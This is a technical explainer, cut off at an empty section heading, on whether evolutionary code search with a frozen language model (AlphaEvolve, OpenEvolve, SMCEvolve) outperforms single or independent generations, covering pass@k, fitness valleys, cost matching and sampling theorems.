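# Can a sequence of code edits by a frozen language model exceed what the model can produce in one generation?

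## What the question asks, and what counts as "beyond a single generation"

A large language model writes text, including computer code, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how probable each next token is, and after training the weights normally stay fixed. Such a model can still be used in a long search. Ordinary software sends the model a programming task, runs and scores the program it returns, and sends the better programs back with a request for an improvement, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve made the method well known by finding mathematical constructions and algorithms that beat the best on record. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* describes a commercial version.

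The search changes only the text in the model's prompts, not the model itself. Whether the model could have written the final program in one generation depends heavily on what "could have written" means.

### One small program and its edits

Circle packing is a common test for these systems. The task is to place 26 circles in a square of side 1, without overlap, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. As Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, explain, a program only has to output a list of centres and radii, and checking such a list automatically is easy. A search could start from this:

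```python
def pack():
    r = 1/12
    grid = [(r + 2*r*i, r + 2*r*j, r) for j in range(6) for i in range(6)]
    return grid[:26]
```

The program lays out a six-by-six grid of equal circles and keeps 26 of them, for a score of 26/12, or 2.167.

The first prompt contains the task, this program and its score. It goes to a *frozen model*, one whose weights stay fixed throughout the search. The model replies with one *generation*, which is its complete output for one prompt, including any reasoning it writes before the answer. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), the reply usually consists of blocks that each quote a passage of the parent program and give its replacement, which software then applies. The new or edited program is a *proposal*. An *evaluator* is a program that runs a proposal and returns either a score or a pass/fail result. Here it checks the circles and adds up their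 radii.

Suppose the first proposal changes only `r`, raising it to 1/10. The sixth column sticks out of the square, and the evaluator returns a fail. The second proposal raises the radius too, but switches to a five-by-five grid and puts a 26th circle of radius 0.0414 into the gap between four neighbours. It scores 2.5414. Software stores this program in the *archive*, the set of earlier programs from which it draws new parents, and the next prompt includes it instead of the old one. A later edit might pass the layout to a numerical optimiser that adjusts all the centres and radii at once. The best published searches reach scores near 2.636.

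The jump from 2.167 to 2.5414 needed several changes together. A larger radius alone pushes circles out of the square, and a five-by-five grid alone yields 25 circles when the task requires 26. A *fitness valley* is a place like this, where several changes must be made together before the score rises. Searches do seem to get stuck there. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports running OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, on this task with the model gpt-5.2-codex. Its best score after about 1,500 proposals per run was 2.54142, which matches the score of the grid with one small extra circle to the last printed digit. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the search got stuck on that grid.

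*Selection* is the rule that decides which programs the search keeps and edits further. Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Revise Step-by-Step*, compare hill climbing, which always edits the best program of the latest batch, with a genetic algorithm, which shows the model two earlier programs and asks it to combine them. OpenEvolve, as Ishibashi and colleagues configured it, takes a parent from the top fifth of programs 70% of the time and from the remaining four fifths otherwise, to keep the search from settling on one idea too early. A program's *lineage* is the chain of parents that leads to it from the starting program. It is usually much shorter than the search. In 121 recorded runs of 100 iterations each, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, found that the median winning lineage was six edits long on mathematical tasks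 and four on competitive programming.

All of this is *sequential search*, in which the model generates later programs by editing earlier ones or with earlier programs and their scores in the prompt. The alternative is *independent sampling*, or best-of-N, which draws N programs separately from the same prompt and keeps the best. These draws come from the model's *prior*, the probability that the frozen model gives each program when the prompt contains only the task. Sequential search changes the prompt and therefore the probabilities, so a program can be a likely edit of its parent but a very unlikely answer to the task alone.

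A model can edit a program for some outside task, or it can edit the *scaffold*, the ordinary code (prompts, tools, control flow) that turns a model into an agent. Neither kind of edit changes the model's weights, and only a change of weights alters the probabilities that the model assigns to outputs for a given prompt.

### Four readings of "beyond"

A claim that a sequence of edits went beyond a single generation can mean any of these:

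1. The sequence reached a program that the model cannot emit in one output at all.
2. It reached a program that the model could emit, but with a probability too small for any affordable number of tries.
3. It reached a score above that of the average single output.
4. It reached a score above the best of N independent outputs that cost as much in total.

A search can beat the model's average output without any editing. If the scores of independent programs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score would be 0.5, and the best of nine would average 0.9. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early code-writing model, on 164 short Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. A second try and an evaluator are enough to produce this kind of gain, so a paper that compares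 a finished search only with the model's typical output has not shown that the editing helped.

Showing that a single generation cannot produce a program at all would be a much stronger result, but the cases where this holds are mostly uninteresting. Some arise from length, because every model or service caps the size of an output and a chain of edits can assemble a file longer than the cap. The programs in these searches are much shorter than that. Novikov and colleagues give 10 to 20 lines for FunSearch and up to hundreds for AlphaEvolve. At roughly a dozen tokens per line, 500 lines take 6,000 tokens, and Ishibashi and colleagues let OpenEvolve's model write 32,768 at a time.

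The other source is truncated sampling. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability above zero, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Many systems sample from only some of these tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, 2026). Any text that contains a discarded token then has probability zero. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) found that top-p sampling at 0.95, the setting that both Chen and colleagues and Ishibashi and colleagues used, rules out about 4% of the tokens that human writers chose in English prose. The share for code may well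 differ.

But this barrier comes from truncated sampling, so turning truncation off removes it. It also applies to exact text, while an evaluator scores what a program does. Many different texts compute the same function, so even if the model can't generate one version of a program, it may be able to generate an equivalent one.

If sampling is not truncated and the output limit is long enough, every program has a nonzero probability of appearing in a single generation. Saying that the model "can" produce a program in this sense is therefore useless. The remaining dispute is over how improbable the program was before the search began, and whether the search did better than spending the same money on independent tries.

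### Rare programs and pass@k

The standard measure here is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds. If each independent sample passes with probability *p*, all k fail with probability (1 − *p*)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k.

Chen and colleagues show three of their problems, which a single Codex sample solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The last problem is to write a function that undoes a simple cipher. The table includes these probabilities and adds a hypothetical program with a chance of one in a million.

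| Chance per sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2 |
| 0.17 | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 17 |
| 0.005 | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% | 598 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | about 3 million |

For small *p*, the last column is roughly 3/*p*. The model is very unlikely to solve the cipher problem in one sample but routinely solves it within a thousand, so a single failed output is weak evidence that the model cannot produce a program. But at 5,000 tokens per sample, a fair figure for recent experiments, a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million program requires about 15 billion tokens.

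In practice *p* is unknown. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k by drawing n samples, counting the c that pass, and computing 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include no pass. One pass in 200 samples gives a pass@100 of 0.5; inserting 1/200 into the simple formula gives 0.39, and the simple formula underestimates on average. The method needs at least k samples, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate exists with fewer. This makes it hard to show that a search found a program of negligible prior probability. If 8,000 independent samples contain no such program, the count supports only the statement that *p* is probably below about 0.0004. That result is consistent with both one in ten thousand and one in a trillion, so a claim that *p*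 is negligible also needs support from argument.

Pass@k also assumes that the samples are independent draws for the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. A chain of edits breaks that condition at the second step, so its success rate must be estimated by running the whole search many times.

Nor is *p* a fixed property of the model. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025), in *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on competition problems. One sample solved 40.3% and 200 repeated samples solved 55.6%. They then had the same model write down observations about each problem, combine them into different plans, and turn the plans into code, and 200 programs made this way solved 77.0%. The weights were the same and no test results went back to the model. Repeated sampling had mostly produced small variations on the same mistaken idea,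 and different text in the prompt moved the odds. (Each planned program took several model calls, so this was not a comparison at equal cost.)

### What counts as one generation, and what counts as equal cost

Within one generation, a model writes each token with all the earlier ones in view, so a model that reasons at length before answering can draft a program, notice a fault and revise it in the same output. Unless it has tools, though, it can't see what actually happens when the code runs. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), letting a model reason for longer in one output beat a majority vote over parallel outputs. A single generation from a reasoning model is therefore harder for a search to beat than one from a model that answers at once.

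The number of proposals can also be larger or smaller than the number of generations. *TurboEvolve* (2026) describes a system that requests several distinct programs in one response. In the AlphaEvolve-style loop of *ThetaEvolve* (2025), one response contains written reasoning and one or more edits, which together make one child program. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) contrasts plain code-block proposals with coding agents, which work on a whole repository, plan and use tools. Such an agent calls its model many times before it submits a proposal.

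Ishibashi and colleagues gave OpenEvolve and their own agent-based system, Vesper, the same model and 40 million tokens each for circle packing. OpenEvolve made about 1,500 proposals of 26,500 tokens each and reached 2.541. Vesper, in one configuration, made 452 proposals of 89,600 tokens each and reached 2.636. The proposal counts aren't directly comparable, because each Vesper proposal was itself a short sequential search in which an agent ran code, read the errors and repaired them. There were only two runs per configuration, and the two systems also differ in other ways.

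The choice of unit can bias a comparison with independent sampling just as badly. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 logged runs of three search methods on five tasks. One search proposal took 1.3 to 1.8 model calls on average and used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because its prompt includes the current program and part of the archive. One independent sample used 4,100 to 6,000 tokens. Comparisons usually allow both sides the same number of proposals, which gives the search about six times as many tokens.

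With tokens matched instead, the search methods beat independent sampling by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 pairs of method and task. The other three pairs, with leads of 23 to 28%, all came from one geometry problem. Those figures are for gpt-5-mini. With gemini-2.5-flash, the average lead on three of the tasks was 30%, so the margin depends on the model as well as the task. One apparent fivefold lead was not real, because the evaluator had accepted a program that scheduled three transactions instead of the required 300. A higher score counts as evidence of exceeding a single generation only if the program does the task.

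Matching methods by tokens is not neutral either, because tokens don't measure the compute spent on evaluation. Six times as many samples means six times as many programs to run, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that evaluator time in AlphaEvolve grows in proportion to the number of model calls. This hardly matters for circle packing, but Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating a single proposal. When evaluation takes that much compute, a comparison at equal tokens would heavily favour independent sampling. Gideoni and colleagues match some of their comparisons by dollars and others by the number of evaluations or elapsed time, depending on what is scarce in each task.

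Even a fixed total can go into either one long search or many short ones. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, varied that split and found that the ranking of methods changed with it. On one task, the method that looked worst from a single start was the best from forty starts.

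## Why a chain of small edits can reach what one draw almost never does

The usual explanation for why a chain of edits can beat single draws by a large margin is elementary probability. Several unlikely changes rarely appear together in one draw, but they can accumulate one at a time if the search keeps each one it finds.

### Six changes at one chance in twenty

Suppose a program needs six changes, and the frozen model has a 0.05 probability of making each one correctly. (These numbers are made up for illustration.) If the model must make all six in one generation, and the successes are independent, the probability is 0.05^6, or about 1.6 in 100 million. It would then take an average of 64 million independent draws to get one program with all six changes correct.

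If the model instead tries one change at a time, and the score rises with each correct change, the search keeps each improved program and edits it next. Each change takes 1/0.05 = 20 proposals on average, so all six take 120. For a 95% chance of making all six, the chain needs about 210 proposals, while independent sampling needs about 190 million draws.

The model doesn't improve along the chain, so its chance of getting the sixth change right is still one in twenty, the same as for the first. The chain helps because it keeps the correct changes after a failure. A wrong edit wastes one proposal and leaves the earlier changes in place, whereas an independent draw with five correct changes and one wrong one is worthless, and the next draw starts again from nothing. The chance that a single draw succeeds is therefore the product of the chances for each change, while the number of proposals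 a chain needs is the sum of the waits for each change.

If a solution needs k changes, each with probability p, generating it in one draw takes 1/p^k draws on average, while a chain that makes the changes one by one takes k/p proposals. The gap widens very fast with the number of changes and closes as the changes get easier. Two changes at 0.05 take 400 draws or 40 proposals, and six changes at 0.5 take 64 draws or 12 proposals. For six changes, single draws become more efficient than the chain when p is above about 0.7. At 0.8, they take 3.8 draws on average, against 7.5 proposals.

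### The same result in bits

An event with a chance of 1 in N carries log2 N bits of information, so selecting a program with a chance of 1 in 64 million requires 25.9 bits. Choosing the best of n candidates can raise the chance of any particular program by a factor of at most n, so one choice supplies at most log2 n bits. For a single choice among 120 candidates, that limit is 6.9 bits. Dividing the same 120 candidates into six successive choices among 20 raises the limit to 6 × 4.32 = 25.9 bits, the amount required to select the program.

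This is an upper limit, and selection usually achieves less. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) measures the average shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It proves that best-of-n shifts a model's output distribution by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which, divided by ln 2 to convert it to bits, is 5.5 bits for 120 candidates. Earlier papers had often treated this formula as exact, but the true shift can be much smaller. If a model has only two equally probable outputs, the shift never exceeds one bit however many samples the search draws, because selection can do no more than pick the better output every time.

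For 20 candidates the bound is 3.0 bits, so six rounds supply at most 17.7 bits on average, which is less than the 25.9 bits needed. A search that allowed exactly 20 proposals for each change and then moved on regardless would get all six changes right only 7% of the time. The chain above avoids this by moving on only when a change has scored, so quick steps leave more proposals for slow ones.

The bit count measures distance from what the chain would produce if the search accepted edits regardless of their scores, not from what the model would produce in a single generation. The two starting points coincide in the example only because both use 0.05. *SMCEvolve* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) treats the prior and the model's edits of a given program as separate distributions, and its method accepts or rejects each edit by reward.

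Independent sampling can need fewer attempts than a chain of edits if the model is more likely to get each change right when it writes the whole program. Suppose the model has seen many similar programs in training and gets each of the six changes right half the time when it writes the whole program, but only one time in twenty when it edits. Independent sampling then needs 64 draws on average, and the chain still needs 120 proposals. The two methods need the same number of attempts when the probability of getting each change right in a single draw is about 0.45. So a long chain of selected edits doesn't by itself show that the model was unlikely to produce the final program in a single generation.

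### The same argument for bit strings

Researchers proved results of this kind for evolutionary algorithms, which search by random variation and selection, long before anyone used a language model to propose the variations. The simplest one they study is the (1+1) algorithm, which *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (Doerr and Kötzing, 2021) analyses in detail. The algorithm stores one string of n bits. At each step it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with a small probability, usually 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.

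LeadingOnes is a standard test function for this algorithm. The score is the number of ones before the first zero, so 11101 scores 3, and the final 1 adds nothing until the fourth bit is also 1. According to *The (1+1) Elitist Black-Box Complexity of LeadingOnes* (2016), Rudolph designed the function in 1997 to refute a conjecture that the algorithm needs only about n log n steps on every function of n bits without local peaks. It needs about n² steps on LeadingOnes. The 2016 paper also proves that any algorithm that stores a single string and never accepts a worse one needs at least on the order of n² steps.

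Doerr and Kötzing derive the exact average number of steps. Suppose each bit flips with probability p. To improve a string with i leading ones, the algorithm must flip the first zero and leave those i ones alone, which happens with probability p(1 − p)^i. Bits beyond the first zero don't affect the score, so they stay random, and half the time the next bit is already correct and the algorithm skips a level. The average is therefore half the sum of 1/(p(1 − p)^i) over all levels. For 100 bits and p = 1/100, this gives about 8,600 steps. Drawing random 100-bit strings until one is all ones would take about 10^30 tries.

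The general tool is Wegener's fitness-level method, which sorts all candidates into levels by score. If the search leaves level i with probability at least p_i per proposal, the expected number of proposals needed to reach the top level is at most the sum of all the 1/p_i. The figure of 120 is that sum for six levels with p_i = 0.05. When the probabilities differ between levels, one very hard change can dominate the sum. Five changes at 0.05 and one at 0.001 give a sum of 1,100 proposals, of which 1,000 come from the hard change.

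The factor (1 − p)^i also explains why the edits should be small. If each finished change has a 0.9 probability of surviving an edit, the expected number of edits for the six-change program rises from 120 to 159, because the search must reject some otherwise good edits that break a finished change. If the model rewrites so much that each finished change survives only half the time, the expected number is 1,260. The effect is milder in the bit-string theory. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives about 0.77n² steps for LeadingOnes at the best flipping probability, and n²/2 for a search that flips exactly one bit each time.

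The analogy is loose, though, because the (1+1) algorithm starts from a random string and flips bits at random, while a language model starts from a plausible program and bases its edits on the code. The theory shows what selection alone can do, but we can't derive the value of p for a real model and task from it.

### Changes that score only together

A fitness valley breaks the sum into unequal parts. If two of the six changes raise the score only when both are present, the search has to make them in one proposal, with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. That takes 400 proposals on average, the other four changes take 80, and the total is 480. Larger groups are far worse:

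| Changes that score only as a group | Expected proposals |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| 2 | 480 |
| 3 | 8,060 |
| 4 | 160,040 |
| All 6 | 64 million |

The chain loses its whole advantage only in the last row, but a group of four already puts the target beyond most budgets.

Evolutionary theorists study valleys with jump functions. On a string of n bits, the score of a jump function rises with the number of ones until only k zeros are left, then drops and stays low until every bit is 1. To cross this valley, the (1+1) algorithm must flip all k remaining zeros in a single step, and it takes on the order of n^k steps for that to happen. For 100 bits, the climb to the edge of the valley takes roughly a thousand steps. Crossing it takes about 27,000 more if k is 2, and about 2.7 million if k is 3. Doerr and Kötzing prove that the chance of avoiding the valley from a random start is at most on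 the order of 2^−n.

A search that sometimes keeps worse programs can make two edits one at a time, even if the first lowers the score. If it stores the program with the first edit in an archive of ten and picks parents at random, the first edit takes 20 proposals and the second about 200, because the search picks the right parent only one time in ten. The total of 220 is still less than the 400 needed to make both edits at once. With twenty programs in the archive, the total rises to about 420 and the benefit disappears. An archive therefore helps only if it is small or the selection rule favours the useful failures. The score can't identify them because it is low for all the failures.

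Language models can also cross a valley by making two related changes in one edit, whereas random bit flips are independent. The probability of making both changes is 0.05² only if the model makes them independently, and it often won't. In circle packing, a model that switches to a five-by-five grid has an obvious reason to add the missing 26th circle in the same edit. What counts as a valley therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

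### When one idea brings the rest with it

The same dependence shrinks the chain's advantage. Suppose the first correct change is the key idea and still has probability 0.05, but each of the other five then succeeds with probability 0.8. One draw gets everything right with probability 0.05 × 0.8^5 = 0.0164, so independent sampling needs about 61 draws on average. The chain needs an average of 20 proposals for the idea and 5/0.8 = 6.25 for the rest, or about 26. Its advantage falls from a factor of more than 500,000 to a factor of 2.3.

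By Oved and colleagues' token counts, a search proposal uses about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, which more than cancels the chain's 2.3-fold advantage in this example. In the original example, the chain would still use only the equivalent of 720 independent samples, far below the 64 million that independent sampling needs. A task with one hard insight and a routine implementation therefore suits independent sampling, while a task with several separately hard parts suits editing.

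### What the evaluator has to provide

The advantage of small edits depends on a score that rises after each correct change. If the evaluator returns a pass only when all six changes are right, a program with five of them scores the same as a program with none, and selection has no partial progress to keep. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves a formal version of this for generating a string of D bits that meets a constraint, without a verifier for partial outputs. For some such tasks, every algorithm needs at least 2^(D−1) queries on average, because a query gives no information about a hidden string unless it matches the string exactly. For 27 bits, that is 67 million queries, close to the 64 million in the six-change example.

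Most programming tasks give more feedback. An evaluator can report the share of tests passed, and even when that score doesn't change, an error message changes the next prompt. *Understanding Scattered Forest Search* (Tanaka and Sato, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which each failed test rules out some repairs that are inconsistent with the result, so the set of candidates shrinks even if the score doesn't rise. The proofs assume that a test result never rules out a correct repair. This is a strong assumption in the paper's own setting, because the language model writes the tests that guide the repairs, and a wrong test could rule out a correct repair.

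Accepting wrong edits is especially damaging in a chain because correct edits are rare. Suppose the evaluator accepts every correct edit and 1% of wrong ones. Wrong edits outnumber correct ones by 19 to 1, so only 84% of accepted edits are correct, and the chance that six accepted edits are all correct is 35%. If the evaluator accepts 5% of wrong edits, that chance falls to 2%. A wrong edit accepted early also becomes the starting point for all later edits, unless the search keeps older programs or checks the result again later.

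When no evaluator exists, agreement between samples can sometimes replace it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a fixed model, gpt-4.1-mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one, and the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call received the current position and the strategy and returned one move. The system sampled each move repeatedly until one answer led every other by three votes, discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted because these tended to be wrong. It completed the puzzle without an error.

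The math is similar to that of the six-change example. If each move is right with probability p and one call must produce m moves, the expected compute contains a factor of 1/p^m. With one move per call, the compute for s moves grows only as s ln s. Without voting, a model that gets 1% of moves wrong has a 37% chance of making even 100 moves without an error. If a move must lead by four votes to be accepted, the formula gives the model a 99% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right, using about four samples per move.

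But voting works under conditions that a search for new programs rarely meets. In the paper's analysis, the right move must have a probability above 0.5. Errors must also be largely independent between samples, and one move in the run took 18 rounds of voting to settle. The researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. An edit with a one-in-twenty chance would lose the vote, so a chain of improbable edits needs an evaluator that can identify the rare correct edit.

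### Dead ends and restarts

The figure of 120 proposals also depends on a correct next edit always being available. Some starting programs are based on an idea that no small edit can fix. A model that keeps revising its own output may also return to programs it has already written, and further proposals then add nothing new.

Tanaka and Sato compare two methods. One repeatedly revises a single program, forming a chain. The other writes N starting programs, then keeps returning to them while improving the repair instructions. Their model assumes that the chain revisits old programs more and more often as it grows. They derive a lower bound on the chance that the search still has a candidate that can be repaired correctly. For the chain, this bound stays below 1 at any length. With N starting programs, each repairable with probability at least q, the bound is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If q = 0.3, the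 bound for ten starting programs is 97%. The chain's actual chance may be higher than its bound.

The best number of starts has to be determined by experiment. Oved and colleagues found that the best split between starts and iterations depended on the search method, the task and the total budget. On one task, the best number of iterations was well below the usual setting, and using the rest of the budget for more starts would have raised the score.

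Many systems combine independent draws with successive edits. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that control mobile networks, which draws 16 initial programs and then makes 12 rounds of four edits. With the same fixed model and 64 proposals each, the search kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first draws. This is what we would expect if a good program needs several changes that are each unlikely on their own, but the two methods may have used different numbers of tokens.

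### One long chain of thought against many short ones

In the six-change argument, independent sampling would eventually succeed by luck. A stronger argument is that some problems need many steps of computation that depend on earlier ones, so short attempts barely beat guessing. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves results of this kind for chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

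The problem uses a graph, a set of points with links between some of them. The model receives the links in random order, a starting point s and two targets, exactly one of which is connected to s by a path. The task is to identify that target, and a random guess is right half the time.

One of their theorems concerns transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, with bounded depth and limited numerical precision. It assumes that TC⁰ does not contain L, which is unproven but widely believed. Roughly, this means that circuits of fixed depth cannot solve every problem that a computer can solve with very little memory. Under this assumption, a transformer can solve the problem with one chain of thought whose length grows polynomially with the size of the graph, but a majority vote over any polynomial number of constant-length chains does no better than guessing as the graph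 grows. The proof shows that many short chains plus a vote still amount to a circuit of fixed depth.

The exponential gap comes from a different theorem with a stronger simplification. It models a chain of thought as an algorithm that starts at s and can only look up the neighbours of points it has already found. The graph is a row of d junctions, with a short route of length l and a long route of length 2l from each junction to the next. The algorithm can't tell in advance which route is short, so if the budget is only slightly above the length of the shortest path, it has to guess right at most of the junctions. A majority vote then needs a number of runs exponential in d to be right two thirds of the time.

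For d = 100, their bounds imply that a chain with a budget 5% above the shortest path is right at most 50.12% of the time. A majority vote would need at least about 34,000 such chains to be right two thirds of the time, while a single chain about two and a half times as long is right at least 98.9% of the time.

Experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues fit this picture. They trained small transformers on graphs with five junctions and added dead ends. A model that learned from full search records, including wrong turns, always found a valid path. A model that learned only from shortest paths essentially never did. It couldn't tell the branches apart, so its success rate was close to that of choosing randomly at every junction, 1 in 768. The odds multiply across junctions as they did across changes in the six-change program, and the longer chain avoids this by recovering from wrong turns. Three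 open models with about 32 billion weights each showed a similar trend, but once their chains were long enough, using extra compute for more samples worked better than lengthening the chains further. The researchers caution that the results cover only graph connectivity and that the neighbour-query model has no direct theoretical backing.

A sequence of code edits resembles a long chain of thought because the saved program carries intermediate results from one short generation to the next. However, the theorems compare lengths of reasoning, not numbers of calls, and they involve no evaluator. They are therefore evidence against relying on many short, independent attempts, but they favor an outside search over one long generation only when the work is too long for one output or depends on the results of running the code.

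## What the formal results guarantee and what they rule out

SMCEvolve, a search system built by Jiang and colleagues, comes with a theorem that covers the whole loop of frozen model, evaluator and selection. The earlier theorems about chains of thought involved no evaluator, and the worked examples used invented probabilities. The SMCEvolve theorem is the closest thing in this literature to a guarantee, so its assumptions matter.

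### A target built from the prior

The theorem treats the search as drawing samples from a distribution, not as finding a maximum. Let p₀(x) be the prior of program x and R(x) its reward, meaning its score. The target distribution is

p*(x) = p₀(x) · e^(βR(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(x) · e^(βR(x)) over all programs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how much the reward counts. At β = 0 the target is simply the prior, and as β grows the target concentrates on the programs with the highest reward. Jiang and colleagues show that this is the unique distribution that maximises the average reward minus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. A small β therefore makes it expensive to move far from the prior.

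A program with a prior of zero also has a target probability of zero, because zero times any factor is zero. This excludes very little, since without truncated sampling every program that fits into one output has a prior above zero. The factor can be large enough to make a program with a tiny prior likely. Jiang and colleagues set β to 20 in their experiments, and e^20 is about 485 million. If the six-change program, with its prior of 1.6 in 100 million, has a reward of 1 and every other program has a reward of 0, its target probability is 88%.

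The size of the shift depends on the gaps between rewards, though. If all the other programs score 0.5, the factor falls to e^10, about 22,000, and the target probability of the six-change program is only 0.03%. Gaps in real tasks can be even smaller. On one circle-packing task, the full system reached 0.9993 and four altered versions of it reached only 0.9379. If those scores enter the formula unchanged, the better program's target probability is only 3.4 times that of a lower-scoring program that started out equally probable.

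### Sequential Monte Carlo, step by step

Nobody can sample from the target directly, because Z is a sum over all possible programs. Sequential Monte Carlo approximates it by moving a population of programs through a series of intermediate distributions, each with a higher β than the last. SMCEvolve first draws N programs independently from the prior, with β at 0. Each round then goes as follows:

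1. The system chooses the next value of β.
2. It gives each program a weight of e^(ΔR), where Δ is the increase in β.
3. It resamples, drawing N parents with probabilities proportional to the weights. Programs with high rewards tend to appear several times, and some with low rewards disappear.
4. The model edits each parent.
5. The system accepts the edited program with a probability that depends on its reward and the current β, and otherwise keeps the parent. Steps 4 and 5 run K times in a row for each parent.

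The rounds continue until β reaches its final value.

The system chooses the next β using the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For eight programs, it equals 8 when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 when one program has nearly all the weight. The system takes the largest increase in β that keeps this number at 90% of N. If four programs have a reward of 0.5 and four have 0.9, the increase is 1.73, which makes each better program twice as likely as each worse one to become a parent.

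The acceptance rule becomes stricter as β rises. It always accepts an edit that raises the reward. An edit that lowers the reward by 0.1 has an 84% chance of acceptance at β = 1.73 and a 14% chance at β = 20, so the search can cross a shallow fitness valley in early rounds but mostly can't in late ones.

The effective sample size also determines when the search stops, but this rule can't distinguish a population that has converged on good programs from one that has stalled, a flaw Jiang and colleagues criticise in other systems. The rule depends only on differences in reward within the current population. If all eight programs are stuck at the same mediocre score, their weights are equal for every β, so β rises as fast as the settings allow, from 0 to 20 in three rounds, and the search stops just as it would after a success.

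### The bound and its assumptions

The theorem concerns averages over the final population. Take any fixed function f that assigns each program a number between −1 and 1, such as a rescaled reward. For suitable choices of N, K and the number of rounds T, the average of f over the final population is within ε of its average under the target, with probability at least 3/4. The number of model calls, N × T × K, is at most of the order of

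max(1/ε², 1/κ) · βΔ_R / (1 − ρ),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here κ is the threshold for the effective sample size (0.9 in the experiments), Δ_R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward, and ρ is a number below 1 that measures how slowly repeated edits forget their starting program.

The result rests on five assumptions:

- The reward has a finite, nonzero range over the programs that the prior can produce.
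- The starting programs are independent draws from the prior.
- Neighbouring distributions overlap enough. If p_old and p_new are the distributions before and after an increase in β, the average of (p_new/p_old)² under p_old is at most 1/κ.
- The edit-and-accept step preserves the current distribution, so a population that already follows it still does so after the step.
- From any starting program, K steps bring the distribution of results to within C·ρ^K of the current one, for some constant C. The distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any set of programs.

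The first two conditions are easy to satisfy. The rule for choosing β is meant to satisfy the third, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not prove it does. The result depends mostly on the last two.

Rejection sampling, the simplest way to sample from the target, draws programs from the prior and keeps each with a probability proportional to e^(βR). With β = 20 and rewards between 0 and 1, it may need up to e^20, or about 485 million, draws for every program it keeps. The bound is attractive because the corresponding factor is βΔ_R, which is 20 in this case. The chain of six edits showed a similar reduction, needing 120 proposals instead of 64 million draws.

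But the factor 1/(1 − ρ) can cancel the entire gain. Suppose again that the target gives the six-change program a probability of 88%. The last assumption then requires that K steps from any starting program end at the six-change program almost 88% of the time. If partial progress earns no reward and the model can reach the program only through a single edit with a one-in-64-million chance, K has to be in the hundreds of millions. If the model can get there through a series of modest edits that each score, a far smaller K may be enough. The theorem assumes an editing process that reaches improbable programs at some rate and calculates how many steps are needed at that rate. It doesn't show that edits reach those programs in few steps. A model that keeps returning to the same few ideas would have a ρ very close to 1.

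Jiang and colleagues give no estimate of ρ for a real model. If we ignore constants and logarithms and set ε = 0.1 and βΔ_R = 20, the formula gives 4,000 calls for ρ = 0.5 and 200,000 for ρ = 0.99. Their runs used between 128 and 480 calls. The theorem also requires N to be at least on the order of 1/ε², which is 100 programs for ε = 0.1, but the experiments used two populations of eight. At that size, the guarantee would be too loose to be very informative even if every assumption held.

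The guarantee also implies little about the best program found, which is usually what the user wants. A program with a target probability of 0.03% can be missing from the final population without violating a guarantee that allows an error of 0.1. Jiang and colleagues rely on experiments for evidence about the best score. SMCEvolve beat three other evolutionary systems on 29 of 34 tasks in mathematics, runtime optimisation and equation fitting. The comparison used the best of three runs each, and SMCEvolve used fewer calls on average. They did not compare it with independent sampling.

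### The acceptance rule that an API does not support

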